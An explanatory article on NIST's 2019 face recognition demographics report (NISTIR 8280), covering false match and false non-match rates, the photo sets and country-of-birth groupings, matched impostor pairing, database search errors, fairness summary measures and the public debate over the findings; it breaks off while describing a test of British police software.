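# NISTIR 8280: how Patrick Grother and colleagues measured demographic differences in face recognition (2019)

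## What the 2019 report measured and the two errors of face recognition

Face recognition algorithms compare two photographs and score how alike the faces are. Phones, border gates and police databases use that score to determine whether the photographs show the same person. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published a test of whether such algorithms make more errors on some groups than on others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government files. They compared error rates by sex, by age, and by race or country of birth. The rate at which an algorithm wrongly matches two different people often differed between groups by a factor of 10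 to more than 100, while the rate at which it fails to match two photographs of the same person usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka were computer scientists in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Grother ran the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which the National Academies' *Speaker Biographies* describe as the world's largest independent public testing programme for face recognition algorithms. NIST ran the tests to help US agencies and police decide where and how to use the technology, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. The benchmarks are free, open to developers worldwide, and run on photographs that NIST does not share (NIST, 2025). NIST used the name Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 to 2023, then split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, for checking identity, and the Face Analysis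 Technology Evaluation, for tasks such as estimating age.

The first two parts of the series covered the overall accuracy of one-to-one comparison and of database search. The third broke the errors down by demographic group. NIST ran the algorithms as black boxes, feeding in photographs and recording the scores without examining how the software produced them. Grother's team did not retrain or adjust the algorithms, or invite the developers to do so, because customers normally run such software without adapting it to their own photographs. Some of the algorithms were prototypes that customers could not yet buy. The team also did not average results across algorithms, because a working system usually runs only one. Grother and colleagues liken a mean over many algorithms to the average of the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. The annexes therefore contain more than 1,200 pages of charts,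 mostly one chart per algorithm.

NIST has continued to measure demographic differences since 2019. Its *FRTE Demographics* page has a table of both error rates by age, sex and race, which NIST updated in March 2025. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences between groups persist in the latest one-to-one results.

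### From photograph to decision

A face recognition algorithm first finds the face in the photograph. A second component, typically a neural network, then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity. The developer trains this network on photographs labelled by person, but in use it mostly receives photographs of people who were not in the training set. No part of the network represents a particular individual.

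The next component compares two feature vectors and produces a similarity score. Each developer chooses its own scale, so a score of 0.8 from one algorithm cannot be compared with a 0.8 from another. The last component is the threshold, T, which the operator sets as a matter of policy, usually at a value the developer has specified. A score at or above T counts as a match, and a lower score counts as a non-match.

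A tester, unlike the operator of a live system, knows whether two photographs show the same person (a genuine pair) or different people (an impostor pair). A genuine pair that scores below the threshold is a false non-match, which happens when the person's appearance has changed or the photographs differ too much in quality or pose. An impostor pair that scores at or above the threshold is a false match, which happens when the algorithm rates two people's faces as similar.

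Let u₁ to u_N be the scores of N genuine pairs and v₁ to v_M the scores of M impostor pairs. Grother and colleagues define the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) like this:

FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) Σ H(uᵢ − T), summed over the N genuine scores

FMR(T) = (1/M) Σ H(vⱼ − T), summed over the M impostor scores

H(x) equals 1 when x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each sum therefore counts the scores at or above the threshold. Ten invented scores are enough to see it work:

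| Kind of pair | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66, 0.52 |
| Impostor | 0.71, 0.58, 0.44, 0.30, 0.12 |

With T at 0.60, four of the five genuine scores reach the threshold, so FNMR is 1 − 4/5, or 20%. One impostor score, 0.71, also reaches it, so FMR is 1/5, or 20%. Raising T to 0.75 excludes that impostor score and lowers FMR to zero, but it also excludes the genuine score of 0.66 and doubles FNMR to 40%. The algorithm is the same at both thresholds. The operator has reduced false matches by accepting more false non-matches, and no change to the threshold can reduce both.

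The algorithm gets eight of the ten pairs right at both 0.60 and 0.75, so its accuracy is 80% at either setting. However, it lets an impostor through at 0.60 but not at 0.75.

Real systems run at much lower false match rates than ten scores can show, typically from one in a hundred down to one in a million, according to Grother and colleagues. By the "rule of three", a test that finds no false match in M independent comparisons can only put the true rate below about 3/M, so a claim of one in a million needs around three million impostor pairs. In practice it needs more, because the same photograph appears in many pairs, so the comparisons are not independent.

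When an algorithm cannot extract any features from a photograph, NIST assigns a score of zero to every comparison involving that photograph, which raises FNMR and lowers FMR. A developer could in theory exploit this by rejecting difficult photographs. Grother and colleagues think the risk is small because the software cannot determine whether a photograph will be used in a genuine pair, an impostor pair or both.

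### Who bears each error

On a phone, a false non-match locks out the owner, who tries again, while a false match opens the phone to somebody else. The lock protects the phone's owner, so members of a group with a high false match rate get a weaker lock.

When a border gate fails to match a traveller to their own passport photograph, the traveller has to wait, try again or go to an officer. A false match is a problem for the border agency, because it admits someone travelling on another person's document. How much that matters depends on how many people try it. Grother and colleagues point out that impostors almost never turn up in some access control systems, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the only rate that matters in practice.

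A watchlist search reverses much of this. The system compares one photograph with every face in a database and should return nothing for a person who is not in it. If it returns a name anyway, the error harms someone who made no claim about their identity and may not know about the search. Grother and colleagues mention false accusation, detention and deportation. A miss benefits the person on the list and harms the agency looking for them. In NIST's announcement of the results, Grother drew the same contrast between a phone that will not open and a wrong name on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

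A difference between groups can be a nuisance, a security hole or an injustice, depending on which error it concerns and where the software is used. Grother and colleagues therefore keep the two error rates separate and ask others to report both, for each group, at the same threshold. A year earlier, Grother said in Leonard's *Facial recognition* (2018) that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage. The team also has a smaller objection to "accuracy" in database searches. A drop in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% doubles the misses, and with them the delay and inconvenience, even though the change looks trivial.

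### Gender classifiers and the case for a new test

Much of the public argument about biased face recognition rested on two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested software for labeling a face as male or female, not face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 34.7% with IBM's product, 34.5% with Face++, from a company based in China, and 20.8% with Microsoft's. For lighter-skinned men, it never exceeded 0.8%. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) added products from two more companies and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.37% with Amazon's and 22.50% with Kairos's.

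A gender classifier assigns one photograph to a category its developer built in, whereas a recognition algorithm compares two photographs without such categories, and the sex, age and origin of both people can influence the score. Their error rates can't be compared directly either. A coin toss would get a person's gender wrong half the time, while evaluators often judge recognition systems at one false match in 10,000 impostor pairs. Even if a company's gender classifier mislabels a third of darker-skinned women, that doesn't show how well its recognition software works for them.

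Grother and colleagues attribute the mix-up to "a confusion in terminology" and recommend that anyone who reports bias name the class of algorithm involved. This correction applies more to those who cited the MIT work than to Buolamwini and Gebru, who did it. They described their subject as gender classification throughout and ended by calling for the same analysis of face detection, identification and verification.

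Grother and colleagues also accept the MIT studies as a "cautionary tale" showing that a person's demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that the quality of that software varies considerably between developers. Both proved true of face recognition as well. The other prompt for the test was a Georgetown University investigation of face recognition in American policing. Buolamwini and Gebru cite its estimate that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans.

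### Earlier tests of recognition

Researchers had already tested recognition itself. Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, reviewed about thirty years of these tests and concluded that nearly every algorithm studied had performed differently on faces of different races. But most of the tests were of software that deep neural networks began to replace in 2014, and only a handful of studies had examined the newer algorithms.

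The most informative study came from the Florida Institute of Technology. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) ran four algorithms on 53,231 mugshots of 13,119 people. All four gave African Americans higher scores than Caucasians on both impostor and genuine pairs, so at a fixed threshold African Americans had more false matches and fewer false non-matches. The usual comparison sets a separate threshold for each group to equalize their false match rates, then compares their false non-match rates. It would have hidden this pattern, because by that measure two of the algorithms did better on Caucasians and two on African Americans. Operators hardly ever set separate thresholds. Grother and colleagues praise the study on this point, but they consider two of its algorithms too inaccurate to represent commercial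 products.

Cavazos and colleagues, a team led from the University of Texas at Dallas, tested four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces. All four needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to keep the false match rate the same for both groups. The photographs showed only 389 university volunteers, and one algorithm belonged to the older generation. Grother and colleagues add that the study did not report the other error, false non-matches, at a fixed threshold.

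The third group of researchers worked at the Maryland Test Facility, which runs trials for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2019 John Howard's team there took images of a few hundred adult volunteers with 11 capture devices and ran them through one leading commercial algorithm. Impostor pairs of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as random pairs. Contrary to the other evidence, the study also found more false matches among White men than among Black men. According to Cavazos and colleagues, the team thought the wide range of ages among the volunteers might explain this. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) later noted that if most faces on a wanted list are male, men who are not on it are more likely to be misidentified than women are. In another 2019 study, researchers at the facility examined 11 commercial systems and found that genuine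 pairs scored lower for people with darker skin.

All of these studies dealt with one-to-one comparison. According to Grother and colleagues, nobody before them had described group differences for algorithms that search a database. The earlier samples were also small. The Florida study, by far the largest, compared only two racial groups. A few hundred volunteers cannot supply enough pairs to measure a false match rate of one in a million separately for, say, women over 65 born in each of two dozen countries.

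## Choosing the photographs, the group labels and the pairs to compare

Government files hold enough faces to measure such small groups. Grother and colleagues used four sets of photographs that US agencies had taken in the course of their work.

| Set | Source and quality | Main use | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | US police bookings, 2002 to 2017; mostly frontal, good quality | Both errors, by sex and race; database searches | Pool of 26,986,919 photographs of 12,331,255 people |
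| Application portraits | Interviews at immigration offices; frontal, good lighting, white background | False matches by country of birth, sex and age | 883,536 photographs in the main test |
| Visa photographs | Applicants from more than 100 countries; good pose, but many copied from paper prints | False matches by age, including small children | No count in NIST's description |
| Border crossing photographs | Travellers entering the US; faces often turned or underexposed | False non-matches by country of birth, sex and age | 1,442,511 genuine pairs with application portraits |

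The mugshot figures come from NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the title that all the annexes share. The mugshot pool is larger than the 18.27 million photographs in the whole study, so the tests can have used only part of it. NIST used 8,201,678 mugshots to plot the two errors against each other for each sex and race.

Mugshots suit this purpose because NIST considered both dark and light skin when the FBI asked it, in the late 1990s, to work out how police should take them. Skin tone matters because large dark or bright areas in a photograph can hide the features of a face. The application portraits are even cleaner because staff take them with dedicated cameras and lights. However, NIST judged their quality by eye rather than with quality-checking software.

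Many of the visa pictures are photographs of paper photographs, which makes them less detailed, but NIST needed them for the youngest faces because the application portraits include nobody under 12.

Grother and colleagues included the border photographs for contrast. Border staff take many photographs quickly, and bright light behind the traveller often leaves the face too dark. The researchers used these photographs only to measure false non-matches, comparing each one with the same person's application portrait.

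### Race in one set, country of birth in the others

Every set came with each person's sex and age, but only the mugshots had a race label. Police records use the FBI's codes, and the study kept four of them: White, Black, Asian and American Indian. White includes Mexicans, Puerto Ricans, Cubans and others of Spanish culture or origin, and Asian includes Japanese, Asian Indians and Samoans. Someone born in Mexico would therefore usually count as White in the mugshots but as Central American in the application portraits. NIST does not know whether the person or the police officer supplied the sex label, and presumably does not know who supplied the race label either.

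The team dropped people whose sex or race was missing, unknown or recorded under an undocumented code. That left 11,569,390 people, about 94% of the pool. Of the photographs in the pool, 60.2% show people labelled White and 33.3% show people labelled Black, compared with 1.1% for Asian and 0.7% for American Indian.

For the application portraits and border photographs, country of birth stood in for race. The team chose 24 countries that had many photographs and comparatively little long-distance immigration, and sorted them into seven regions:

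- Eastern Europe: Poland, Russia, Ukraine
- Central America: El Salvador, Mexico, Nicaragua
- West Africa: Ghana, Liberia, Nigeria
- The Caribbean: Haiti, Jamaica
- East Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia
- South Asia: India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan
- East Asia: China, Japan, Korea, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam

Honduras is also in the written list of regions, but the figures have no results for it. The team left out the small number of portraits with no country of birth listed, or with a sex other than male or female. For tests by age, they also left out people of unknown age.

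Country of birth is more specific than the police codes, which group Vietnamese and Indian people together, and nobody has to judge a person's race to record it. It also matters at a border, where officials already have it. NIST points out that error rates by country would be useful even without any mention of race.

Using country of birth as a proxy for race hides the variety within a country. Vietnam has at least 50 ethnic groups besides the Kinh, who make up about 85% of its population, and NIST does not know whether such differences matter to the algorithms. The proxy also assumes low immigration, which is truer of Japan than of Mexico. This assumption excludes countries such as the United States and Brazil, where people often argue about race. A high false match rate for people born in Nigeria is therefore weaker evidence about Black people born in Chicago than about Nigerians. NIST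 also had some choice in how it grouped countries into regions. It could have split East Asia into north and south, or put Iran and Iraq in a group of their own.

### From random pairs to matched pairs

To make impostor pairs, the team took two sets of application portraits, one of 442,019 photographs and one of 441,517, with no person in both. Each of 126 one-to-one algorithms compared every photograph in the first set with every photograph in the second, producing about 195 billion impostor scores per algorithm.

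Each pair of photographs has labels for the sex, country of birth and age group of both people. Two sexes, 24 countries and five age groups make 240 groups. Pairing each group with every group, including itself, gives 57,600 combinations, such as Polish men over 65 against Mexican women between 20 and 35. The team calculated the false match rate for each combination at a fixed threshold.

In older tests, testers usually paired people at random, or everyone with everyone, without sorting them by demographic group, and reported a single false match rate. This is called zero-effort pairing because the impostor makes no effort to look like the target. If the 240 groups were equal in size, only one random pair in 240 would match on sex, age group and country.

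Grother and colleagues illustrate the effect with an algorithm from Imperial College London. These are its approximate false match rates for people born in Vietnam, all at the same threshold:

| The impostor is | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Anyone | 0.00016 |
| Of the same sex | 0.00030 |
| Of the same sex and age group | 0.00059 |
| From the same country | 0.0013 |
| From the same country and of the same sex | 0.0024 |
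| From the same country and of the same sex and age group | 0.0047 |

The first two rows show why random pairs are misleading. The false match rate was about 0.00030 for same-sex pairs but only about 0.000013 for opposite-sex pairs, which the algorithm almost never confuses. About half of random pairs are opposite-sex, so their overall rate is the average of the two, about 0.00016. Including pairs from different countries and age groups lowers the rate further.

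The rate for Vietnam rises about 30-fold from top to bottom. Across the 24 countries, the same change raised this algorithm's rate by a factor of about 12 to 80.

Matched pairs better reflect how a real impostor would behave. Someone who wants to cross a border on a stolen passport will look for one that belongs to a person of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity, so a test with random pairs understates the risk. Grother and colleagues think random pairing came from fingerprint testing, where it did less harm because genes seem to have no clear influence on the fine pattern of ridges. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has also moved away from fully random pairing and uses only same-sex impostor pairs in the tests it sponsors.

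For the most part, matching does not create the differences between countries. With the Imperial College algorithm, the Vietnamese rate is about 50 times the Polish one whether the pairs are random or fully matched, although matching raises both rates. Somalia is an exception, as its rate is about 80 times Poland's with random pairs and more than 200 times with fully matched pairs. A test with random pairs would still have found large differences, but it would have greatly underestimated the rates.

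NIST matched the mugshot pairs only on sex and race, not age, because the set has too few older people. The mugshot false match rates are therefore probably lower than they would be against impostors of a similar age.

### Sample size and wrong labels

For each sex and race in the mugshots, the team made about 3 million impostor pairs. By the rule of three, that would be enough to measure false match rates down to about one in a million if the pairs did not share photographs.

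The Somali result shows how much it can matter that pairs share photographs. For almost all algorithms, comparisons between Somali faces had the highest false match rate. The figure for men comes from 1,733,116 comparisons, but these involve only 2,632 photographs of 1,974 men, so each photograph is in about 1,300 pairs. If one odd photograph matched every face it was compared with, it alone would produce a false match rate of about 0.00076. The team had set the threshold to give a rate of 0.00003, which is 25 times lower.

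Grother and colleagues gave three reasons for rejecting the idea that the result was an accident. The sample is small only by the standards of this study. False matches are also high between Somalis and Ethiopians, and few people are likely to be on file under both nationalities. With every algorithm, the average score of Somali pairs is high, not just the number of scores above the threshold. This last point seems the strongest, because a few odd photographs or duplicate records could add false matches but could hardly move the average of 1.7 million scores.

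None of these reasons explains the result. In most photographs of Somali women a headdress covers the hair and ears, which might make their faces look more alike, but the men almost never wear one.

Wrong identity labels distort both error rates. If one person is on file under two identities, a correct match counts as a false match. If two people share an identity, a correct rejection counts as a false non-match. Measured false non-match rates fell substantially when NIST (2019) switched its regular one-to-one tests to the newer mugshot collection, which has much more reliable identity labels.

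American Indians had the highest false match rates in the mugshots. Grother and colleagues considered whether some of these matches were really photographs of one person filed under two identities, but discounted this because fingerprints back up the identities in that database. The Imperial College algorithm's false match rate of 0.0068 for American Indian women means about 20,000 false matches in 3 million pairs, far more than stray duplicates would plausibly produce.

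Genuine pairs are scarcer because they need two photographs of the same person. The mugshot test had 1,954,864 genuine pairs for Black men and 10,995 for Asian women. The border test had 241,180 for people born in India and 2,027 for people born in Somalia, including only 146 for Somali-born men aged 45 or under. Even if an algorithm matched all 146 correctly, its underlying false non-match rate for that group could be as high as 2%, while the best algorithm's measured rate in this test was almost always below 1%. NIST therefore resampled the scores to estimate a 95% uncertainty range for each rate. For the smallest groups, this range matters more than the estimated rate itself.

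### Objections to the photographs

The study used no pictures from the internet or surveillance video. Grother and colleagues quote the complaint that NIST's tests on standard portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios". They reply that false matches rise for some groups even in good portraits, that the border photographs are not good portraits, and that some agencies have worked hard to make their everyday photographs meet the standard.

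The first reply is a good one, because if the differences appear in sharp, well-lit, frontal photographs, bad photography can't be the whole cause. But a police force can't learn from those photographs how large the differences are in footage from a street camera. The border photographs don't help with that, since the team used them only for false non-matches. In a later talk, Grother said face recognition is expected to work within a "capture envelope" of limits on pose, lighting, blur and other factors, with the head turned or tilted by only a few degrees. Most of the photographs in the 2019 test come from inside or near that envelope.

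The team did not study cameras either. It had finished photographs but no record of how people and cameras had interacted, so it could not count people whom a camera failed to capture. Such failures may well differ between groups. For example, a camera with a narrow field of view can cut off the top of a tall person's head. Sirotin (2021), of the Maryland Test Facility, noted that the lightness of the face interacts with the camera's sensor, that a person's height probably interacts with the height of the camera, and that eyewear hides part of the face. He suggested adjusting the lighting, moving the camera or asking people to take off their glasses. He still considered it an open question how measures of image quality vary between demographic groups in practice.

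Lighting probably explains one reversal in the results. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in the mugshots, yet in the border test the rates were often highest for people born in Africa. Grother and colleagues saw underexposed dark skin against bright backgrounds in the border photographs but did not measure brightness or contrast.

Grother and colleagues did not measure skin tone in any of the sets. They argue that they would have needed software to estimate it, and that this software might itself work better on some groups than on others. This is a fair point about millions of archived photographs, in which a face may look dark because of the skin or the exposure. But skin tone can still be studied with new photographs. The Maryland researchers photographed their own volunteers and could include skin reflectance in a statistical model, alongside sex, age, height, eyewear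 and the camera. Such a study can separate causes that cannot be separated with the NIST data, though only for a few hundred people.

Grother and colleagues did not build a model of that kind. They cite the volume of data and the need for a separate model for each algorithm, and they expect that a good one would need more information about each photograph than they had. Their results therefore show which groups have higher error rates, but not why. They acknowledge that even the low false non-match rate for Black people in the mugshots may have nothing to do with race, because the groups may differ in the time between mugshots, and ageing strongly affects that rate.

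## Judging a database search or a system in use from the results

When police search a database with a photograph, the software compares that face with everyone on file, so even a very low false match rate can produce a wrong name. Testers therefore count errors per search rather than per pair of faces. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone who scores at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them.

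Grother and colleagues write the second rate as FNIR(N, R, T) because it depends on the number of people in the database (N), the number of candidates the operator looks at (R) and the threshold (T). A detective with one crime scene photograph can set T to zero and look through the 50 most similar faces. Operators scanning thousands of visitors at a stadium don't have the staff to review candidates for every visitor, so they set a high threshold and expect most searches to return nobody.

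### Search results in 2019

The team ran three search tests, all with mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One database held 800,000 White men and 800,000 White women, another held 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, and the third held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 White men. For people in the database, the team searched with a photograph from a later calendar year, taken at most five years after the one in the database. To count false positives, it searched with photographs of equal numbers of people from each group who were not in the database.

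Most algorithms missed Black men less often than White men, usually by well under a factor of two. Those from Idemia, Aware, Tevian and four other developers did not. Most algorithms also missed women more often than men. But without a threshold, they were more likely to put the right photograph near the top of the list for White women than for men. This was less true for Black women. Grother and colleagues suggest that photographs of other Black women in the database may score so highly that they push the right one out of first place.

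False positives differed more. At a fixed threshold, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was often about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men. But with one of Idemia's algorithms, it was nearly the same for Black and White men, for Black men and women, and for White men and women.

The team also looked at the median scores of the wrong people each algorithm returned, this time including Asian faces and databases of up to 12 million people. With many algorithms these scores depended on the sex and race of the person in the photograph, but they hardly did with algorithms from Aware, Idemia, NEC, Tevian and Toshiba. This is good evidence that large differences are avoidable. However, only the few highest scores cause false positives at a strict threshold, and medians don't measure those. The direct comparison of false positive rates included no Asian faces and nobody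 over 40.

Strict thresholds also caused many missed matches. When the team raised the threshold of an Imperial College algorithm until only one search in 10,000 gave a false positive, the algorithm missed half of the people on file. Grother and colleagues attribute this mostly to relatives. They estimate that the mugshots cover a few percent of American adults, which is enough to include many twins and siblings.

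### Fifty candidates and a human reviewer

With the threshold at zero, the software returns its 50 candidates even if the person is not in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an FPIR of 100% for such searches. The rate is the same for every group, so it can't reveal a difference between them. The outcome depends on whether the person who reviews the list picks out a wrong face.

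The reviewer may see the scores next to the photographs, and many algorithms give higher scores when the search is for a Black woman. Grother and colleagues could not say whether this sways reviewers. They cite a study that found little sign that scores influenced fingerprint examiners, but the study did not look at demographic groups. It also found that examiners missed the right candidate more often when it was far down the list.

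The reviewer's work also depends on how often the person being searched for is in the database. Almost everyone who boards a cruise ship is in the ship's database, so the first candidate is usually right. Few casino visitors are on a list of high rollers, so a reviewer there would have to reject all 50 faces in most searches and would get tired. NIST tested the software without reviewers.

### Predicting searches from pairs

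One-to-one results can give a rough forecast of search errors. Suppose that each comparison with a stranger has the same chance of a false match, FMR, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance of getting through N of them without a false match is (1 − FMR)^N, so:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a database holds 1,000 people of one sex from one country, a search for someone of the same sex and country who is not in it returns a wrong person about 4.5% of the time at an FMR of 0.000046, and about 91% of the time at an FMR of 0.0024. The Imperial College algorithm had an FMR of 0.0024 for same-sex pairs born in Vietnam, and the gap between the two rates is close to that algorithm's gap between Vietnam and Poland.

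The false match rates differ by a factor of 52, but the search error rates differ by a factor of only 20 because no rate can exceed 100%. A small ratio between groups can therefore result simply from a threshold that is too low for everyone.

When errors are rare, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is roughly N × FMR, where N is the number of people in the database and FMR is the false match rate. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on file and an FMR of one in a million. Each search then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false positive, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false positives. NIST uses this scaling to answer people who responded "so what?" to the 2019 findings because rates such as 1 in 10,000 looked tiny.

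Real databases mix groups. If a database has nⱼ people from group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which groups i and j falsely match, the model becomes:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ

In NIST's hypothetical example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database produce about 200 false positives for the women and 8 for the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

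NIST warns that the model fails for some products. Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the search. Others link similar faces in a graph and compare the photograph with only some of the people in the database. With some algorithms, FPIR hardly changes as the database grows. NIST therefore tells buyers to test the search itself.

NIST now does this with a database of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 people, which it searches using 858,098 application portraits. It reports results for men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, with the threshold set so that FPIR for East European women is 0.002. With one algorithm, FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. The database has about 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which under the simple model would account for a factor of 3.4 and leave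 a factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of East European women.

### Reducing fifty rates to one number

NIST's current one-to-one table summarises false match rates for 50 groups, made up of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. A buyer who wants to compare algorithms needs a shorter description, and NIST's 2022 report on summary measures, IR 8429, considered several. Here is what four of them give for three groups with false match rates of 0.00003, 0.0003 and 0.003:

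| Measure | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate over best rate | 100 | Every group in between |
| Worst rate over geometric mean | 10 | How the other groups differ among themselves |
| Worst rate over arithmetic mean | 2.7 | Much of the gap, because the worst rate raises the mean |
| Gini coefficient | 0.59 | Which groups do badly |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three rates, here 0.0003. The arithmetic mean is 0.00111, and most of it comes from the worst group. With three groups, the worst rate cannot be more than three times the arithmetic mean, so a ratio of 2.7 is close to the maximum even though it looks small. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is half the average difference between groups divided by the mean, and it runs from 0 to 1.

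All four measures stay the same if every rate becomes ten times higher. An algorithm with false match rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 gets the same scores as one with rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10. The measures also don't account for how many people belong to each group. NIST's table also lists the best and worst rates, and a buyer should read those first. The table's columns for false non-matches compare only regions of birth, so they can't show a difference between women and men.

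Researchers have disagreed about which fairness measure to use. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) applied two proposed measures, one from NIST and one from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, to error rates that Howard copied by hand from an annex to the 2019 report. Howard objected that Idiap's measure combines false match and false non-match rates, which are on very different scales. NIST's measure used ratios, which have no upper limit and are undefined when a group has zero errors. Howard proposed the Gini coefficient instead.

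NIST preferred to divide the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. In July 2022 this ratio was between 1 and 2 for almost all algorithms' false non-matches, but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches. Corsight, a developer that advertised its result as a success, scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. ISO (2024) has since published ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for such tests. It covers this ratio and the Gini coefficient, and NIST describes both as mandatory.

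The differences remain large in some newer software. According to NIST's 2025 slides, an Innovatrics algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 at the same threshold.

### The argument over the findings

Both sides of the debate over face recognition cited the 2019 results within weeks of publication. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, said they confirmed that the technology works far better across racial groups than people had been told. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist.

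Their best argument is that buyers choose a particular algorithm rather than an average one. A police force that chose Idemia's software would have had almost equal false positive rates for the groups in the search tests. A hundredfold difference between groups in another company's product would not affect the people the force searched for.

But the "best" algorithm can mean the one with the fewest misses or the one with the smallest differences between groups. With no threshold, the Imperial College algorithm missed roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the people on file, while Idemia's missed roughly 0.5% to 2%. A buyer who chose between them only by misses would have picked the Imperial College algorithm, the less equal of the two, with a large difference in false positives between Black women and Black men.

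Civil liberties groups stressed that false positive rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to 100, and the harm a false positive can cause. On the day of publication, Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, called the technology far from ready and said the study showed trouble "classifying" darker-skinned women, as *Gender Shades* had. That repeats the confusion between gender classification, which *Gender Shades* tested, and face recognition. A later explainer on the site was more careful and called the researchers rigorous.

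The critics have a stronger case about how face recognition is used. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that a high threshold cannot make up for the poor photographs police often search with, and that police procedures add errors. When EPIC wrote, everyone publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested because of face recognition in the United States was Black. NIST's results make such a pattern plausible, but a few known cases can't show how much of it is due to the software and how much to whom police search for, whom they have on file and how they check a match. NIST adds that poor photographs may widen or narrow the difference in false positives between demographic groups, depending on the algorithm.

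NIST cites the Federal Trade Commission's finding that face recognition at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, produced thousands of false positives. The commission banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* reported that Grother said at publication that statements that generalize across algorithms are usually incorrect. NIST advises owners to "know your algorithm", which makes whoever runs a system responsible for finding out how it performs. If the owner has never tested it by demographic group, they can't cite Idemia's results as reassurance, nor can a critic assume that its results are among the worst.

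### Remedies and reporting

Better photographs reduce false negatives and the demographic differences in false negative rates. Grother and colleagues recommend cameras that detect the face and set the exposure for it, because many offices still use cameras that do neither. They are more cautious about software that rejects poor photographs. In 2016, for example, an automated passport checker rejected an Asian man's photograph because it wrongly classified his eyes as closed.

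Better photography does little to reduce false positives, which occur even in good portraits. Algorithms from other countries tended to have higher false match rates on Chinese faces, but many algorithms from China did not, so Grother and colleagues suggest training on faces from more of the world. Developers who can't get such photographs could instead penalize unequal error rates during training. Grother and colleagues cite Idemia's talk on this idea in November 2018, five months after the company sent NIST the algorithm with nearly equal false positive rates. The test results cannot show whether Idemia had trained that algorithm this way.

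An owner who can't change the software can raise the threshold. Suppose a border agency allows one false match in 5,000 and finds that one group has five times that rate. A higher threshold can bring that group's rate down to the limit, but it causes more false non-matches for all travellers. Grother and colleagues accept that an owner might leave the threshold alone if the group rarely appears, as with elderly people at a nightclub. In 2025, NIST gave the stricter advice to set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR.

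Krishnapriya and colleagues had suggested setting a separate threshold for each group. A passport could record the holder's group, but Grother and colleagues expect that thieves would seek passports from countries with low thresholds. The system's owner would also have to work out the right threshold for every group. Separate thresholds would be harder to use in a database search, because the system usually has no information about which group the person in the photograph belongs to.

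Another option is to require a match on both the face and the iris. Iris patterns differ even between identical twins, and a 2019 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that iris recognition produced no more false matches between people of the same sex, age and race than between other people. Cameras that capture both already exist, but they are little use for surveillance because photographing an iris from far away is difficult and expensive.

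NIST also lists what coverage of bias tends to leave out. As questions for anyone who reports a problem with a system, its points come to this:

- Does the software recognise people, or does it only detect faces or estimate age?
- Did the camera, the face detector or the recognition algorithm cause the error?
- Was it a false positive or a false negative, and how common is the other error?
- What happens to people after such an error?

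### A test of British police software

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory tested the software they used, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It recruited 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets and collected several kinds of photographs of them, including selfies. It then searched for them in a database of about 180,000 photographs, mostly real custody pictures, with equal numbers for each sex and ethnic group.

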